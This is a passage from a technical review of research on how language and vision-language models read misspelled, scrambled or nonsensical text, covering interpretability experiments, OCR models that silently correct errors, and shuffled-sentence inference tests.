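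The choice of test words matters more for the conclusion. Every target had at least ten letters, and the scrambling kept all of them, with the first and last in place. Collision counts for the British National Corpus suggest that hardly any other word fits such a jumble. When only one word fits the letters, the noisy-channel rule gives the same answer for almost any context. Even a reader who used context perfectly would have produced flat curves on these words, so the curves can't show that the models are unable to use context.

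The result is somewhat informative at the highest scramble level. The letters of a fully scrambled word still identify it in principle, but the models recovered it only partly, so context could have improved their recovery but didn't.

However, the models read from left to right, which limits how much context could help them. In one of the study's examples, a football club makes a profit "due to its good relatinioshp with the dictator". The words "with the dictator" come after the target, so they can't affect its hidden state, and replacing them with underscores can't change the score. If the target comes early in the sentence, the input that affects the score is nearly the same at all five context levels. The few words before a target are also often poor clues to a particular long noun.

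Kaplan and colleagues provide some independent support. They used words as short as four letters and included deletions among the typos, yet removing the hundred tokens before each word lowered the recovery rate only slightly. Together the two studies make it fairly likely that a model's first reading of a damaged word depends mostly on the word's letters. Neither study measured what happens later in the text, once the model has seen "with the dictator" and its attention can go back to the damaged word. An effect of context would most likely appear with typos that produce another real word, such as "form" for "from" or "cat" for "cart", when measured at the words that follow.

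### Heads and neurons that respond to damage

Wei and colleagues also measured how much attention the last token of a word gives to the word's own tokens. This attention grew with the scramble level at every layer. In the smallest model, the same three heads in the final layer focused on the word's tokens at every scramble level. The researchers call these heads form-sensitive and suggest that they specialise in processing word form. Part of the growth comes from adding up attention over all the word's tokens, since an intact word has one token and a scrambled one has several. They didn't switch off any heads, so this evidence is only correlational.

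Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) switched off parts of language models in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*. The models had to name a word from its definition, for example "cygnet" from "a young swan". The researchers kept only the definitions that a model answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word, as in "a youneg swan". To control for the odd tokens a typo creates, they also split the clean word into as many pieces as the misspelled one, such as "y" and "oung".

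A neuron here is a single unit in a feed-forward part, and its activation is the number it outputs. For each neuron $n$ the researchers calculated

$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\big(s_n^{\text{clean}},\, s_n^{\text{split}}\big)$$

where $s_n$ is its average activation on each kind of text. They called the top 0.5 percent typo neurons, and used a similar comparison to pick out 1.5 percent of the attention heads as typo heads. In the Gemma 2 models many typo neurons were in the early layers, while in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models they were more often near the end. All the models had many in the middle.

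The table shows the percentage of words that two Gemma 2 models named correctly after the researchers switched off various parts.

| Switched off | 2B, clean | 2B, typo | 27B, clean | 27B, typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 86 | 100 | 95 |
| Random neurons | 98 | 87 | 98 | 94 |
| Typo neurons | 84 | 73 | 96 | 91 |
| Random heads | 87 | 80 | 35 | 33 |
| Typo heads | 81 | 75 | 69 | 67 |

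Switching off the typo neurons did more harm than switching off random ones, so they do something useful. But in the small model, switching them off lowered scores by 16 points on clean text and 13 on text with typos, so these neurons matter for reading in general. In the large model, the typo heads mattered much less than heads chosen at random. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell neurons that repair typos from neurons that typos merely disturb.

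They also conclude that the typo neurons in the middle layers correct typos using the wider context. That claim relies on earlier accounts of what the middle layers do. The experiment never varied the context, so it doesn't test the claim.

### Which layers are responsible

The evidence doesn't support the idea that the model's processing goes wrong at the layer where the noisy hidden states differ most from the clean ones.

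*How Perturbations Propagate* compares the effects of six kinds of noise across the layers of GPT-2, a small, old model. The noise types are random characters, keyboard typos, random tokens, random words, synonyms and shuffled tokens. Random characters and typos made the hidden states least similar to the clean ones, while shuffling tokens left them comparatively similar.

Two features of the design make the ranking unreliable. The noise level is a percentage of characters for some kinds of noise and of words or tokens for others, so the same percentage can do different amounts of damage. Typos also change the number of tokens, so the twentieth token of the damaged text may belong to a different word from the twentieth token of the clean text. The study compares them position by position, and according to the study, this mismatch partly explains the low similarity.

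The study's patching experiments avoid the mismatch by using only random and shuffled tokens, which leave the token count unchanged. The researchers restored the clean output of each of GPT-2's 144 heads, one at a time. Restoring heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to helped most. The rank correlation between copying and recovery was 0.74 for random tokens and 0.60 for shuffled tokens. Restoring a head tests its effect directly, but the link with copying is only a correlation across heads. The experiments included no misspelled words.

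In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) measured how far typos and similar surface noise moved a text's average hidden state from that of the clean text at each layer. They then took questions that a model got wrong because of the noise, restored the clean hidden state at one layer at a time, and counted how many answers became correct.

In Llama 3 8B, the distance from the clean state started small and grew toward the end, while restoring the clean state helped most in roughly the first eight layers. In Llama 3 8B and Phi-3.5, the two models where the method was reliable, the distance and the benefit of restoring were negatively correlated across layers (−0.72 to −0.88). The harm probably happens early, and by the later layers other tokens have already used the damaged version. The growing distance would then be a consequence of that early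 harm.

The experiment is causal but small. It used 50 questions for Phi-3.5 and 100 for Llama 3, and Labiosa and colleagues estimate that each correlation has only three to five independent data points because neighboring layers are so similar. As a check, they also restored all the layers at once, which should recover nearly every correct answer. In three other models, this recovered no more than two thirds, so they treat the results for those models as exploratory. The pattern is also less clear for Phi-3.5, where the distance was already large in the early layers.

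### Attention drawn to misspelled words

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, propose that misspelled words harm a model by drawing its attention away from the rest of the text. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, mostly on text where 10 percent of the words had one typo each. Typos lowered accuracy on all four tests, but fillers such as "um" made almost no difference.

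The diversion ratio is the share of a model's attention that goes to damaged tokens. When 30 percent of the words had letters swapped, the ratio was 17 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and 53 percent in Qwen3.5-9B. It was often larger than the damaged tokens' share of the text.

The interventions suggest that this attention is mostly useful. Reducing attention to tokens whose hidden states looked unusual lowered accuracy on GSM8K by up to 31 points. A model needs to attend to the pieces of a damaged word to join them, so a high diversion ratio may simply be a sign that it is doing so.

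In a further experiment, they gave the model GSM8K problems with swapped letters and restored the attention pattern from the clean run, the clean token vectors that enter the first layer, or both. The table gives the percentage of the lost accuracy that each change recovered. A negative number means the change lowered accuracy further.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
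| Accuracy lost to typos (points) | 34 | 24 | 22 | 14 |
| Clean attention restored | −41 | −25 | −59 | −164 |
| Clean token vectors restored | +56 | +25 | −27 | +21 |
| Both restored | +71 | +54 | +45 | −50 |

Clean attention alone made results worse because the model then attended to the right positions, but those positions held the wrong tokens. Restoring both recovered about half to two thirds of the loss in three models. These numbers are rough because each cell used only 100 problems. Qwen had lost only 14, so each problem shifts its recovery figure by about 7 percentage points.

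Zhu and colleagues' controls give limited support to their claim that noise does harm by breaking words into unusual tokens. Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.2 percent on text with keyboard errors and 66.2 percent on text made equally long with extra clean words. It scored 68.2 percent on text with swapped letters, which broke up the tokens just as much as the keyboard errors did. In another control, scanning errors broke up more tokens than any other noise but hardly affected Llama 3.3 70B. Together with the tests that split clean text into single characters, these results make it unlikely that unusual tokens are enough to cause the harm.

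Which part of a problem the typo damages seems to matter more than the diversion ratio. Of the GSM8K problems that the models solved when clean, they got 77 percent wrong when swapped letters or digits affected a number, and 33 percent wrong otherwise. Once the analysis accounted for this, the diversion ratio had no predictive value. These results are correlational, but the researchers also ran an experiment in which they damaged either the relevant part of a problem or an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Damaging the relevant part lowered accuracy by 21 points and damaging the irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5, although both drew attention. Even a perfect reader would make some of these errors, because a swap that turns 18 into 81 leaves no sign that the number has changed.

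The study examines only GPT-5.4's answers because the researchers couldn't inspect its attention. With keyboard errors in 10 percent of the words, its average accuracy over the four tests fell from 90.8 to 81.5 percent with reasoning off and from 90.5 to 75.8 percent with reasoning on. With swapped letters, it fell to 85.8 percent with reasoning off and 81.8 percent with reasoning on. On GSM8K, swapped letters lowered accuracy by 15 points without reasoning and 23 points with it.

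Zhu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning passes an early misreading on from step to step, but this is a guess, since they couldn't see the model's internals. Each test had only 100 questions, and a gap of 5.7 points between the two settings on 400 questions is about the largest that chance would easily produce. The gap also contradicts the result for Qwen3-8B, where reasoning removed most of the harm from typos. Damaged numbers can't explain the largest difference, which was on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a text. Keyboard errors lowered the score there by 6 points without reasoning and 23 with it.

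### Writing out the clean problem first

A model can also repair a text explicitly, by writing out a clean version before it answers. Zhuo and colleagues counted how often Qwen3-30B did this with its reasoning mode off, when an invisible character followed each visible one. They had the same model sort the answers by whether they contained a correct clean version, a flawed one or none.

| Prompt | Correct version | Flawed version | No clean version | Problems solved |
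|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 22.4% | 44.9% | 32.7% | 43.4% |
| Told to remove the meaningless characters | 82.2% | 17.2% | 0.5% | 66.0% |
| Shown one worked example | 87.5% | 12.4% | 0.1% | 78.8% |

Without special instructions, the model solved 93 percent of the problems it had copied out correctly, 28 percent of those it had copied out with errors and 33 percent of those it hadn't copied out. These figures are weak evidence that copying helps, because a problem that is easy to read is easier both to copy and to solve. Changing the prompt gives better evidence, since the problems stay the same. Llama 3.1 70B, which rarely wrote a clean version unprompted, rose from 10.0 to 50.8 percent when the prompt included a worked example. Some of the gain may come from information about the noise, however, since the instruction describes it and the example shows it.

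In its clean versions of the text, the model wrote "the" as one token and not as t, h and e, even when the worked example spelled out its clean text character by character. Zhuo and colleagues take this to mean that the model's layers have already recovered the word by the time the model writes it, and that writing mainly helps the model assemble the meaning of the whole problem. They also found attention heads in Qwen3-14B that attend mostly to the real letters and skip the invisible characters. They didn't switch these heads off, so it is unknown whether the heads do the filtering.

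When the damage is visible, the benefit of writing a clean version depends on how much of the text the model can still recover. With 30 percent of the words shuffled, Qwen3-30B solved 76.0 percent of the problems when told to write a clean version and 68.8 percent when told not to. With every word shuffled, the instruction made little difference (34.5 percent when told to and 35.0 percent when told not to). With typos in 70 percent of the words, the model solved fewer problems when told to write a clean version (9.1 percent) than when told not to (14.5 percent). When given neither instruction, it still wrote a flawed clean version in about half of its answers to the text with typos, and it solved only 4 percent of the problems where it did so.

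## When models read text in images by guessing from context

A vision-language model takes an image as well as text. Its vision encoder divides the image into patches and turns them into vectors called image tokens. A language model then writes the output one token at a time, based on the image tokens and what it has already written. Many organisations now transcribe documents with these models instead of conventional optical character recognition (OCR). In a conventional OCR system, one program finds the lines of text on a page, then another identifies the characters in each line. Such a system has little or no language prior, while a vision-language model has the full prior of its language model.

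Transcribing an image is the cleanest test of whether the language prior overrides the letters. Researchers damage a text, render it as a sharp image and ask the model to copy it. The damaged string is the correct answer, so nobody has to check whether the answer survived the noise. Every letter is legible, so the noisy-channel rule gives context almost no weight. The damage also doesn't break up the model's input tokens, because the model receives patches of an image instead of pieces of words. If the page shows "prbolem" and the model writes "problem", the likely source of the error is the language prior, because nothing on the page spells "problem".

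### Signs, cards and hidden letters

Text recognition systems guessed in this way before vision-language models existed. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied systems that read words in photographs in *On Vocabulary Reliance in Scene Text Recognition*. Every method they examined read words in its vocabulary better than words outside it.

Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, found the same weakness in vision-language models by editing photographs of signs. They changed "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL" and "PULL" to "PULLa", and the models still answered "MOTEL" and "PULL". The researchers then collected 1,730 test items focused on text without meaning, such as isolated numbers and incomplete words. People scored 96.8 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 45.3. Some of the images have covered or faint lettering, so part of that gap probably comes from difficulty making out the letters.

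Other tests damage the image without changing the text. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, add blur, distortion and artificial snow to pictures of documents and charts, then ask questions about them. Using context is reasonable when the letters are hard to see, so errors on these images are less useful for judging whether a model relies on its prior over clear evidence.

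*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on identity cards, receipts and invoices with some letters completely hidden. In the paper's example, the word "Beautiful" has a partly covered "e" and a fully covered "t" and "i". The right answer keeps the "e", which a person could still make out, and leaves blanks for the other two. A model that writes "Beautiful" loses marks even though it guessed correctly, because the same habit would invent a digit in an identity number or a prescription. GPT-4o averaged 30 out of 100 on this test and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 35. GPT-4o scored lower on the clear letters (23) than on the obscured ones (36), which suggests that it also had trouble with the unusual answer format.

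### Pages with nothing to predict

DeepSeek built DeepSeek-OCR to compress text by encoding a page as 64 to 400 image tokens. A language model then writes the text back out. DeepSeek reported 97 percent precision when the text had fewer than ten times as many tokens as the image. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tested how much of that precision comes from the language model.

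The test used 112 English pages, with the text of each rendered as a clean image. A second version replaced key words with absurd ones that look similar, such as "breadflutter" for "butterfly". A third version contained only strings of two to ten random letters in mixed capitals and small letters. The table gives the precision for three settings of DeepSeek-OCR, ordered from fewest image tokens to most.

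| Setting | Normal text | Absurd words | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 88.0 | 76.8 | 19.8 |
| Small | 95.2 | 91.6 | 42.1 |
| Base | 97.9 | 97.3 | 61.7 |

With more image tokens, the model depends less on the words making sense. Absurd words lower its score by 11 points in the Tiny setting and by less than 1 in the Base setting. The loss on random letters shrinks from 68 points to 36, which is still large.

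The errors show the language model guessing words from context. One page contained the phrase "has already been breadboxed in other whispers of the Squeaker". DeepSeek-OCR read "Squeaker" as "Square" and, later in the sentence, "rebound" as "rebroadcast". In another version of the same page, it silently corrected "ayreadl" to "already".

A few dozen image tokens may not be able to hold the shape of every letter on a dense page, and once that information is lost the language model can only guess. These results therefore don't prove that the model guessed even when its image tokens encoded the letters clearly. The effect of page length fits a loss of information in the image tokens. In the Tiny setting, absurd words lowered the score by 2 points on pages of 600 to 700 text tokens and by 20 points on pages of 1,200 to 1,300. The user can't see this loss of information because the page itself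 is sharp.

Models rely entirely on guessing when an image contains far too much text. Liang and colleagues rendered long stories as images, including one about a phonograph in a bookshop. At 2,500 tokens, the model in the Base setting copied the opening almost perfectly, though it changed the name of a street. At 3,000 tokens, it began with a sentence about the growth of the Internet, and by 8,500 it produced only meaningless markup.

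Other models that turn an image directly into text also did much worse on random letters. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model, fell from 98.7 to 56.8, and HunyuanOCR, a model specialised for documents, fell from 97.8 to 38.0. PaddleOCR-v5, a conventional pipeline, fell only from 94.4 to 89.5, which shows that the random letters were legible.

Liang and colleagues conclude that all models that go directly from image to text depend severely on their language prior, but their results are more varied. The larger version of MonkeyOCR, which they place in this group, lost 17 points, far less than the 40 to 60 they describe as typical. Separate stages don't guarantee a good result either. The pipeline MinerU scored 3.7 on random letters, but it had scored only 8.9 on normal text. Its layout program had marked the whole page as one box, which isn't evidence of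 how MinerU uses language.

### A few damaged words on an ordinary page

Real documents are mostly ordinary words, with a few misspellings, names and codes among them. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) introduces FaithC4, a test modeled on such documents. It has 1,455 single-page documents made from web text, 500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean. Each page comes in a clean version and in versions with about 5 percent of the characters changed, all printed in the same sharp nine-point type.

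The damage takes three forms. The word "standard" becomes "sdanartd" when the program scrambles its inner letters, "stsndord" when it substitutes look-alikes, and "xkpmewqi" when it replaces the whole word with random letters. The researchers damaged only words of at least four letters. Chinese has no spaces between words, so they damaged runs of four characters instead and did not use scrambling.

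Lee and colleagues ran 15 systems on the pages. Eight were general-purpose vision-language models, five were vision-language models specialised for documents, and two were conventional OCR systems, Tesseract and docTR. The prompt for the general-purpose models asked for all the text in the image and didn't mention errors, so the results show what the models do by default. (An explicit instruction to copy errors reduced the losses in the two models that the researchers tried it on, without removing them.)

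The table gives the word error rate on clean English pages for some of the systems, and how many percentage points each kind of damage added to it.

| System | Type | Clean | Scrambled | Look-alikes | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| docTR | Conventional | 0.55 | +0.12 | +0.45 | +0.11 |
| Tesseract | Conventional | 0.31 | +0.17 | +0.72 | +0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.34 | +0.13 | +0.23 | −0.01 |
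| MinerU2.5-Pro | Document | 0.16 | +0.61 | +0.84 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General | 0.40 | +1.94 | +1.98 | +0.59 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | Document | 0.25 | +3.42 | +2.48 | +0.76 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General | 0.30 | +3.31 | +3.04 | +1.33 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General | 1.38 | +6.90 | +6.77 | +3.21 |

Scrambling affected 7.3 percent of the English words. If a model misread every scrambled word and no others, its error rate would rise by 7.3 points, and InternVL's increase was close to that.

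Six of the eight systems have error rates between 0.16 and 0.40 percent on clean pages, but they differ by a factor of more than twenty once the text is damaged. A system's score on clean text is therefore almost useless for predicting whether it copies misspellings faithfully.

According to Lee and colleagues, noise harms conventional OCR least, specialised models more and general-purpose models most in all three languages. This order fits the English results reasonably well, but random characters break it in Chinese and Korean. In Chinese, they raised Tesseract's error rate by 0.70 points and slightly lowered that of Qwen3-VL-4B. In Korean, they raised Tesseract's error rate by 3.59 points, more than that of any vision-language model. Tesseract also got 40 percent of Korean words wrong on clean pages, so its steadiness under other kinds of noise is of little use for Korean documents.

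### Why random letters do the most harm in one test and the least in the other

Random letters hurt DeepSeek-OCR and competing systems the most, but they hurt 14 of the 15 systems tested on FaithC4's English pages the least. Part of the difference is because FaithC4 sets the amount of corruption by the share of characters changed. A random substitution changes every letter of a word, while a scramble leaves some in place. Changing 5 percent of the characters therefore means corrupting only 4.1 percent of the words with random letters, compared with 7.3 percent with scrambling and 7.7 percent with look-alikes.

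That doesn't explain all of it. For olmOCR, each scrambled word adds about 0.47 word errors to the page, and each random word adds about 0.19. A scrambled or look-alike word is close to a real word that the language model can substitute for it. A random string like "Xkpmewqi" isn't close to any real word, so the model has no better candidate than the letters on the page.

In Liang and colleagues' test, every word on the page is random, so the model has no intact sentences to use as context and its score depends entirely on how well it reads single letters. Mixed capitals make this harder because a capital "O" or "W" differs from its lowercase form mainly in size. The test measures how well a model reads without its language prior, while FaithC4 measures how often the prior interferes when most of the page is normal.

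### How often models rewrite

Lee and colleagues sorted the errors on damaged words into four classes to separate rewriting from ordinary misreading. An error is "rewritten" if the output is the original, undamaged word. It is "close" if the output is at most two edits from the damaged word, an error any OCR system occasionally makes. It is "moderate" if the output still shares at least half its characters with the damaged word, and "wrong" otherwise.

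Lee and colleagues report 58.63 percent "rewritten" for olmOCR on scrambled words. This must be a share of the model's errors, because the four classes add up to 100 percent and none of them is for correct answers. Since olmOCR got only 4.81 percent of scrambled words wrong, it rewrote about 2.8 percent of all scrambled words. Lee and colleagues mistake a share of errors for a share of all words when they write that Qwen3.5-4B rewrites 27.4 percent of the damaged words.

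| System | Scrambled words misread | Rewrites among those errors | Rewrites among all scrambled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40% | 46.4% | 4.8% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81% | 58.6% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.95% | 31.3% | 1.2% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | 1.96% | 53.7% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.00% | 27.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.37% | 24.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.60% | 0% | 0% |
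| Tesseract | 0.69% | 0% | 0% |

The ranking changes in the last column, which follows from the other two. InternVL rewrites the most. A high share of LightOnOCR's errors are rewrites, but it makes so few errors that it rewrites only about one scrambled word in a hundred. These rates are low, but a rewrite is harder to spot than other errors because it is a correctly spelled word that fits its sentence.

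Gemini 3 Flash is the exception among the general-purpose models. It made few errors on scrambled English words, none of them rewrites, and no kind of damage raised its error rate by more than 0.23 points. Lee and colleagues attribute rewriting to the strength of a model's language prior, but Gemini almost certainly has a stronger prior than open models with 4 billion parameters, so a strong prior doesn't have to cause rewriting. How much weight a model gives its prior relative to the image seems to matter more, and a better vision encoder or different training could change that weight. Google hasn't published enough about Gemini to show which it was.

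Tests on models of different sizes support this interpretation. In the Qwen3.5 family, the error rate on clean pages fell from 0.39 percent at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.17 percent at 27 billion. The increase in errors on scrambled text showed no trend with model size, and was smallest at 2 billion. Bigger models have stronger priors and better vision, and these effects may roughly cancel out. Gemini's result also has limits, since its error rate rose by 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points on Korean pages.

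### Errors on undamaged words

Damage to a few words also seems to make models misread the words around them. Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.40 percent of words wrong on clean English pages, but 2.93 percent of the undamaged words wrong on pages with scrambled words, a 7.3-fold increase. Lee and colleagues report this as the largest increase among the general-purpose models, and their numbers imply a factor of 9 for olmOCR. The factor was 1.2 for Gemini 3 Flash and docTR.

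An effect like this is plausible because the model writes each word partly based on what it has already written, so one strange word could disturb the next. But another experiment in the same paper gives reason to doubt the size of the effect.

In that experiment, Lee and colleagues highlighted a single word in yellow on each of 500 English pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to reply with only that word. It copied 96.4 percent of the clean words exactly, 76.2 percent of the random ones, 69.2 percent of the scrambled ones and 62.8 percent of the look-alikes. It misread about 31 percent of the scrambled words in this test, compared with 4 percent when it transcribed whole pages.

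The two figures are hard to reconcile. If the model misread damaged words on full pages as often as it did in the highlighting test, those words alone would account for roughly 60 to 85 percent of the rise in its word error rate, depending on the kind of damage, and undamaged words would account for little of it. The program that matched the output to the page may have assigned some errors to the wrong words. Or the highlighting task may be harder, since the model also got 3.6 percent of clean words wrong in it. Until someone rechecks the matching, the factor of 7.3 is uncertain, and so are the low rewriting rates, which rest on the same count of misread words. In the highlighting test, Qwen3-VL-4B rewrote 4.9 percent of scrambled words, about four times the rate on full pages.

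### What happens inside one model

Lee and colleagues also used the highlighting test to look inside Qwen3-VL-4B, which has 36 layers. They recorded the output of the feed-forward network at the last input token, just before the model starts to answer, and compared it between the clean and damaged versions of the same page. The outputs were almost identical up to layer 12, with a cosine similarity above 0.999, and drifted apart from layer 16 on. In the last layer, the similarity was 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for look-alikes and 0.32 for random letters.

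The researchers then sorted the 409 scrambled words into four equal groups by how similar they were to their clean versions in the last layer. The model had rewritten 20 of the words. Of these, 19 were in the most similar group, where they made up nearly a fifth of the words, and none were in the less similar half. Lee and colleagues conclude that a model rewrites a word when the damage barely shifts its internal representation, and copies it when the shift is large.

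The high similarity could be a result of the rewrite rather than its cause. The last layer determines which token the model writes next, so if the model is about to answer "problem" for both the clean and the damaged page, its last layer has to be in a similar state both times. We would then expect to find the rewrite and high similarity together. Similarity in a middle layer would be better evidence, and an experiment that changes the representation and checks whether the answer changes would be better still.

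Word length clearly affected how often the model rewrote scrambled words. It rewrote 8 to 10 percent of those with four to six letters, 3 percent of those with seven, and none of the 138 with eight or more. There were only 18 rewrites among the words with four to six letters and 2 among those with seven, so the exact cutoff may be due to chance.

Qwen3-VL-4B restored short jumbled words more reliably than long ones, which suggests that its rewrites are closer to recognition mistakes than to deliberate unscrambling. A model that deliberately unscrambled words should do best on long ones, because a long jumble usually fits only one word in the dictionary. A short word with two letters swapped still looks much like the original, and the model's prior then leads it to read the original word.

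Lack of attention doesn't seem to cause the rewrites. At some layers the model gave a scrambled word about twice as much attention as the clean one. The group with nearly all the rewrites got slightly less attention (0.00009) than the group furthest from the clean version (0.00012), which the model never rewrote. Liu, Shu and colleagues, however, found that in the models they examined, layers that gave more attention to the region with the text favored the invented word less.

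The two findings are both correlations, and they are compatible because they compare different things. Liu, Shu and colleagues compared the layers of a model, and Lee and colleagues compared words. A layer that attends to the text may carry better information about it, while the model as a whole still gives the prior too much weight on certain words.

In about 4 percent of cases, the model answered with another word from the page, usually one central to its topic. It read "health" as "keto" on a page about a keto diet audiobook, and "coverage" as "robocalls" in an article about robocalls. Lee and colleagues call this context leakage and attribute it to heavy damage. But the model made the same kind of error in 2.8 percent of cases when the highlighted word was clean, so most of these errors were probably not caused by the damage. The model may have failed to find the highlighted word.

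### Codes that no prior can predict

Many documents contain strings that no language model can guess, such as serial numbers. Lee and colleagues tested how well systems could extract Amazon's product codes, strings of ten letters and digits such as B0CNSR37BD, from 150 real product documents. Qwen3-VL-4B, reading the images directly, scored 35 out of 100 and InternVL3.5-4B scored 47. When docTR transcribed the pages and a separate language model picked out the codes, the score was 96.

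The comparison favors the two-step method because its second step used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is much more capable than the small models that worked alone. Qwen3.5-4B scored 94 by itself, so a small vision-language model can do the task. Across 12 systems, those that lost more on FaithC4's random letters also tended to do worse on the codes (a rank correlation of −0.76).

### Greek and Arabic books

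Old printed books are harder for these models to read because the models were trained on less text in the scripts. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five vision-language models with two conventional systems, Tesseract and Kraken, on editions of Ancient Greek and Arabic texts.

On real scans, neither conventional OCR programs nor vision-language models were clearly better. Kraken, an OCR program trained on the same kind of books, was the best or tied for best in both languages, with a median character error rate of 4.1 percent in Greek and 3.1 percent in Arabic. Tesseract, an OCR program without that training, did worse than most of the vision-language models.

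The researchers then rendered clean texts as images and damaged them in two ways. Shuffling the words of a sentence hardly mattered. It raised the median error rate of the vision-language models by at most 0.62 points in Greek and 1.65 in Arabic. Shuffling the letters across a whole sentence, so that no real words remained, had a much larger effect:

| System | Greek | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Kraken | +2.79 | +2.53 |
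| Tesseract | +6.05 | +5.65 |
| LightOnOCR-1B | +12.61 | +14.26 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | +12.62 | +23.56 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +16.85 | +10.55 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | +17.09 | +11.32 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | +42.45 | +26.24 |

Every vision-language model lost more than either conventional system in both languages. The contrast between the two kinds of damage suggests that the prior depends mainly on knowledge of words and spelling, and much less on word order.

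Karamolegkou and colleagues add a caution that applies to all tests in which models copy damaged text. A model may do badly because it repairs the text toward real words or because it has trouble recognising unfamiliar letter sequences, and the rise in the error rate doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

To tell these causes apart, they measured how much each piece of a model's output depends on the image. They had the model process its own transcription twice, once with the image and once without, and compared the probabilities it gave to each token $t$:

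$$\text{gain}(t) = \ln \frac{p_{\text{with image}}(t)}{p_{\text{without image}}(t)}$$

The image gain is the natural logarithm of the ratio between a word's probability with the image and its probability without it. Suppose a model writes "doctor" with probability 0.9 when it has the image. If the probability without the image is 0.001, the gain is the natural logarithm of 900, or 6.8, and the word came from the page. If the probability without the image is 0.6, the gain is only 0.4, because the preceding text already made the word likely.

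The researchers applied this to errors on the Greek scans where a model had replaced a word with a different Greek word. These errors look like typical guesses from context. For olmOCR, their median gain was 0.17, meaning the image made the wrong word only about 1.2 times as probable. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it was 1.97, a factor of about 7. Although the errors look alike, olmOCR was mostly continuing the text from its prior, while Qwen3-VL-8B was responding to something in the image and misreading it.

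The researchers compared wrong words with small slips, such as a wrong accent. In Greek, olmOCR's wrong words depended on the image significantly less than its small slips did, while Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong words depended on it significantly more than its slips did. In Arabic, wrong words had a lower median gain than small slips in all three models the researchers could measure. A fluent mistake is therefore weak evidence of guessing unless someone measures the gain, and a result for one script may not hold for another.

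For people who use the transcriptions, being able to spot errors matters more than knowing what caused them. In Arabic, 44.5 percent of the words that the vision-language models misread were replaced with other real words, compared with 21.9 percent for Kraken and 34.3 percent for Tesseract. Spell checkers don't flag real words, so a vision-language model's errors are more likely to end up in a digital edition.

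Similar errors turn up without any artificial noise. *OmniHandwritingOCR* lists four recurring errors in handwriting transcription, including correcting the writer's mistakes and inserting plausible steps into mathematical derivations. A teacher who used such a system to mark homework could be grading the model's work instead of the pupil's. *When Low CER is Not Enough*, a study of historical Uruguayan documents, found that the corrections are also inconsistent. One of the Qwen models corrected the misspelling "avejas" (for "abejas", bees) but kept "permamentes", so a historian studying the spelling of the period couldn't tell which spellings in the transcription were on the page.

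## Removing meaning from a task while keeping its structure

Tests on damaged text corrupt the letters but mostly leave the context intact. Researchers also do the reverse, keeping every letter readable but removing meaning that could hint at the answer. A model that solves a puzzle about stacking blocks may have applied the rules in the question, or it may have relied on descriptions of stacking in its training text. Changing the puzzle's words while keeping its structure can help show which it did.

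Researchers shuffle the word order, replace content words with nonsense, or give familiar objects and rules arbitrary names. A correct answer supports a different conclusion in each case.

### Shuffled sentences

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "There are boats close to bars and restaurants" follows from a sentence saying that boats lie within feet of the bars and restaurants.

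In *UnNatural Language Inference* (2021), Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues trained models on this task, then shuffled both sentences of each test pair so that no word kept its place. The sentence about the boats became "bars restaurants are There and to close boats". A shuffled sentence makes no statement, so strictly speaking the pair no longer has a right label. A model that keeps its original label was probably relying on the words the two sentences share, not on how those words fit together. A changed label is harder to interpret, because the model may have been using the word order or the odd input may have disrupted its prediction.

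RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, labelled 90.6 percent of the normal pairs correctly. The researchers made 100 shuffled versions of each pair, and for 98.7 percent of the pairs RoBERTa gave the right label to at least one version. This second figure is weak evidence, since a model that picked one of the three labels at random would almost always be right at least once in 100 tries. The average is more informative. When RoBERTa had labelled the normal pair correctly, it gave the same label to an average of 70.7 percent of the shuffled versions. Random guessing would give 33 percent, and a model that ignored word order completely would give 100 percent. A Chinese version of the test gave a similar result (72.6 percent).

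Two human experts labelled 200 shuffled sentence pairs and got 58 and 38 percent right. RoBERTa got all 200 right, but the researchers had selected only pairs that it labelled correctly, so the scores can't be fairly compared. The better expert's score suggests that the words alone give some clues. If one sentence contains "weren't" and the other is nearly the same with "were", contradiction is a good guess whatever the word order.

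The problem was RoBERTa's confidence in its guess more than the guess itself. When Sinha and colleagues trained the model to be as unsure as possible about shuffled pairs, the share of pairs for which it gave the "right" answer on at least one shuffled version fell from 98 to 33 percent, while accuracy on normal pairs stayed at about 91 percent. All these models date from 2020 or earlier, and the researchers trained each one for this single task, so the numbers don't carry over to current chatbots.

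### Nonsense words in a normal sentence

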